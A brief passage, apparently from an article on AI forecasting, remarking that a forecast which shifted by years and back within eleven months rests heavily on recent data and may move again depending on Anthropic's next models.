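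A forecast that moves by several years and back within eleven months depends heavily on the latest few data points. It is reasonable for forecasters to change their minds when the evidence changes, and they may well move the dates again if Anthropic's next models fall back towards the old trend.
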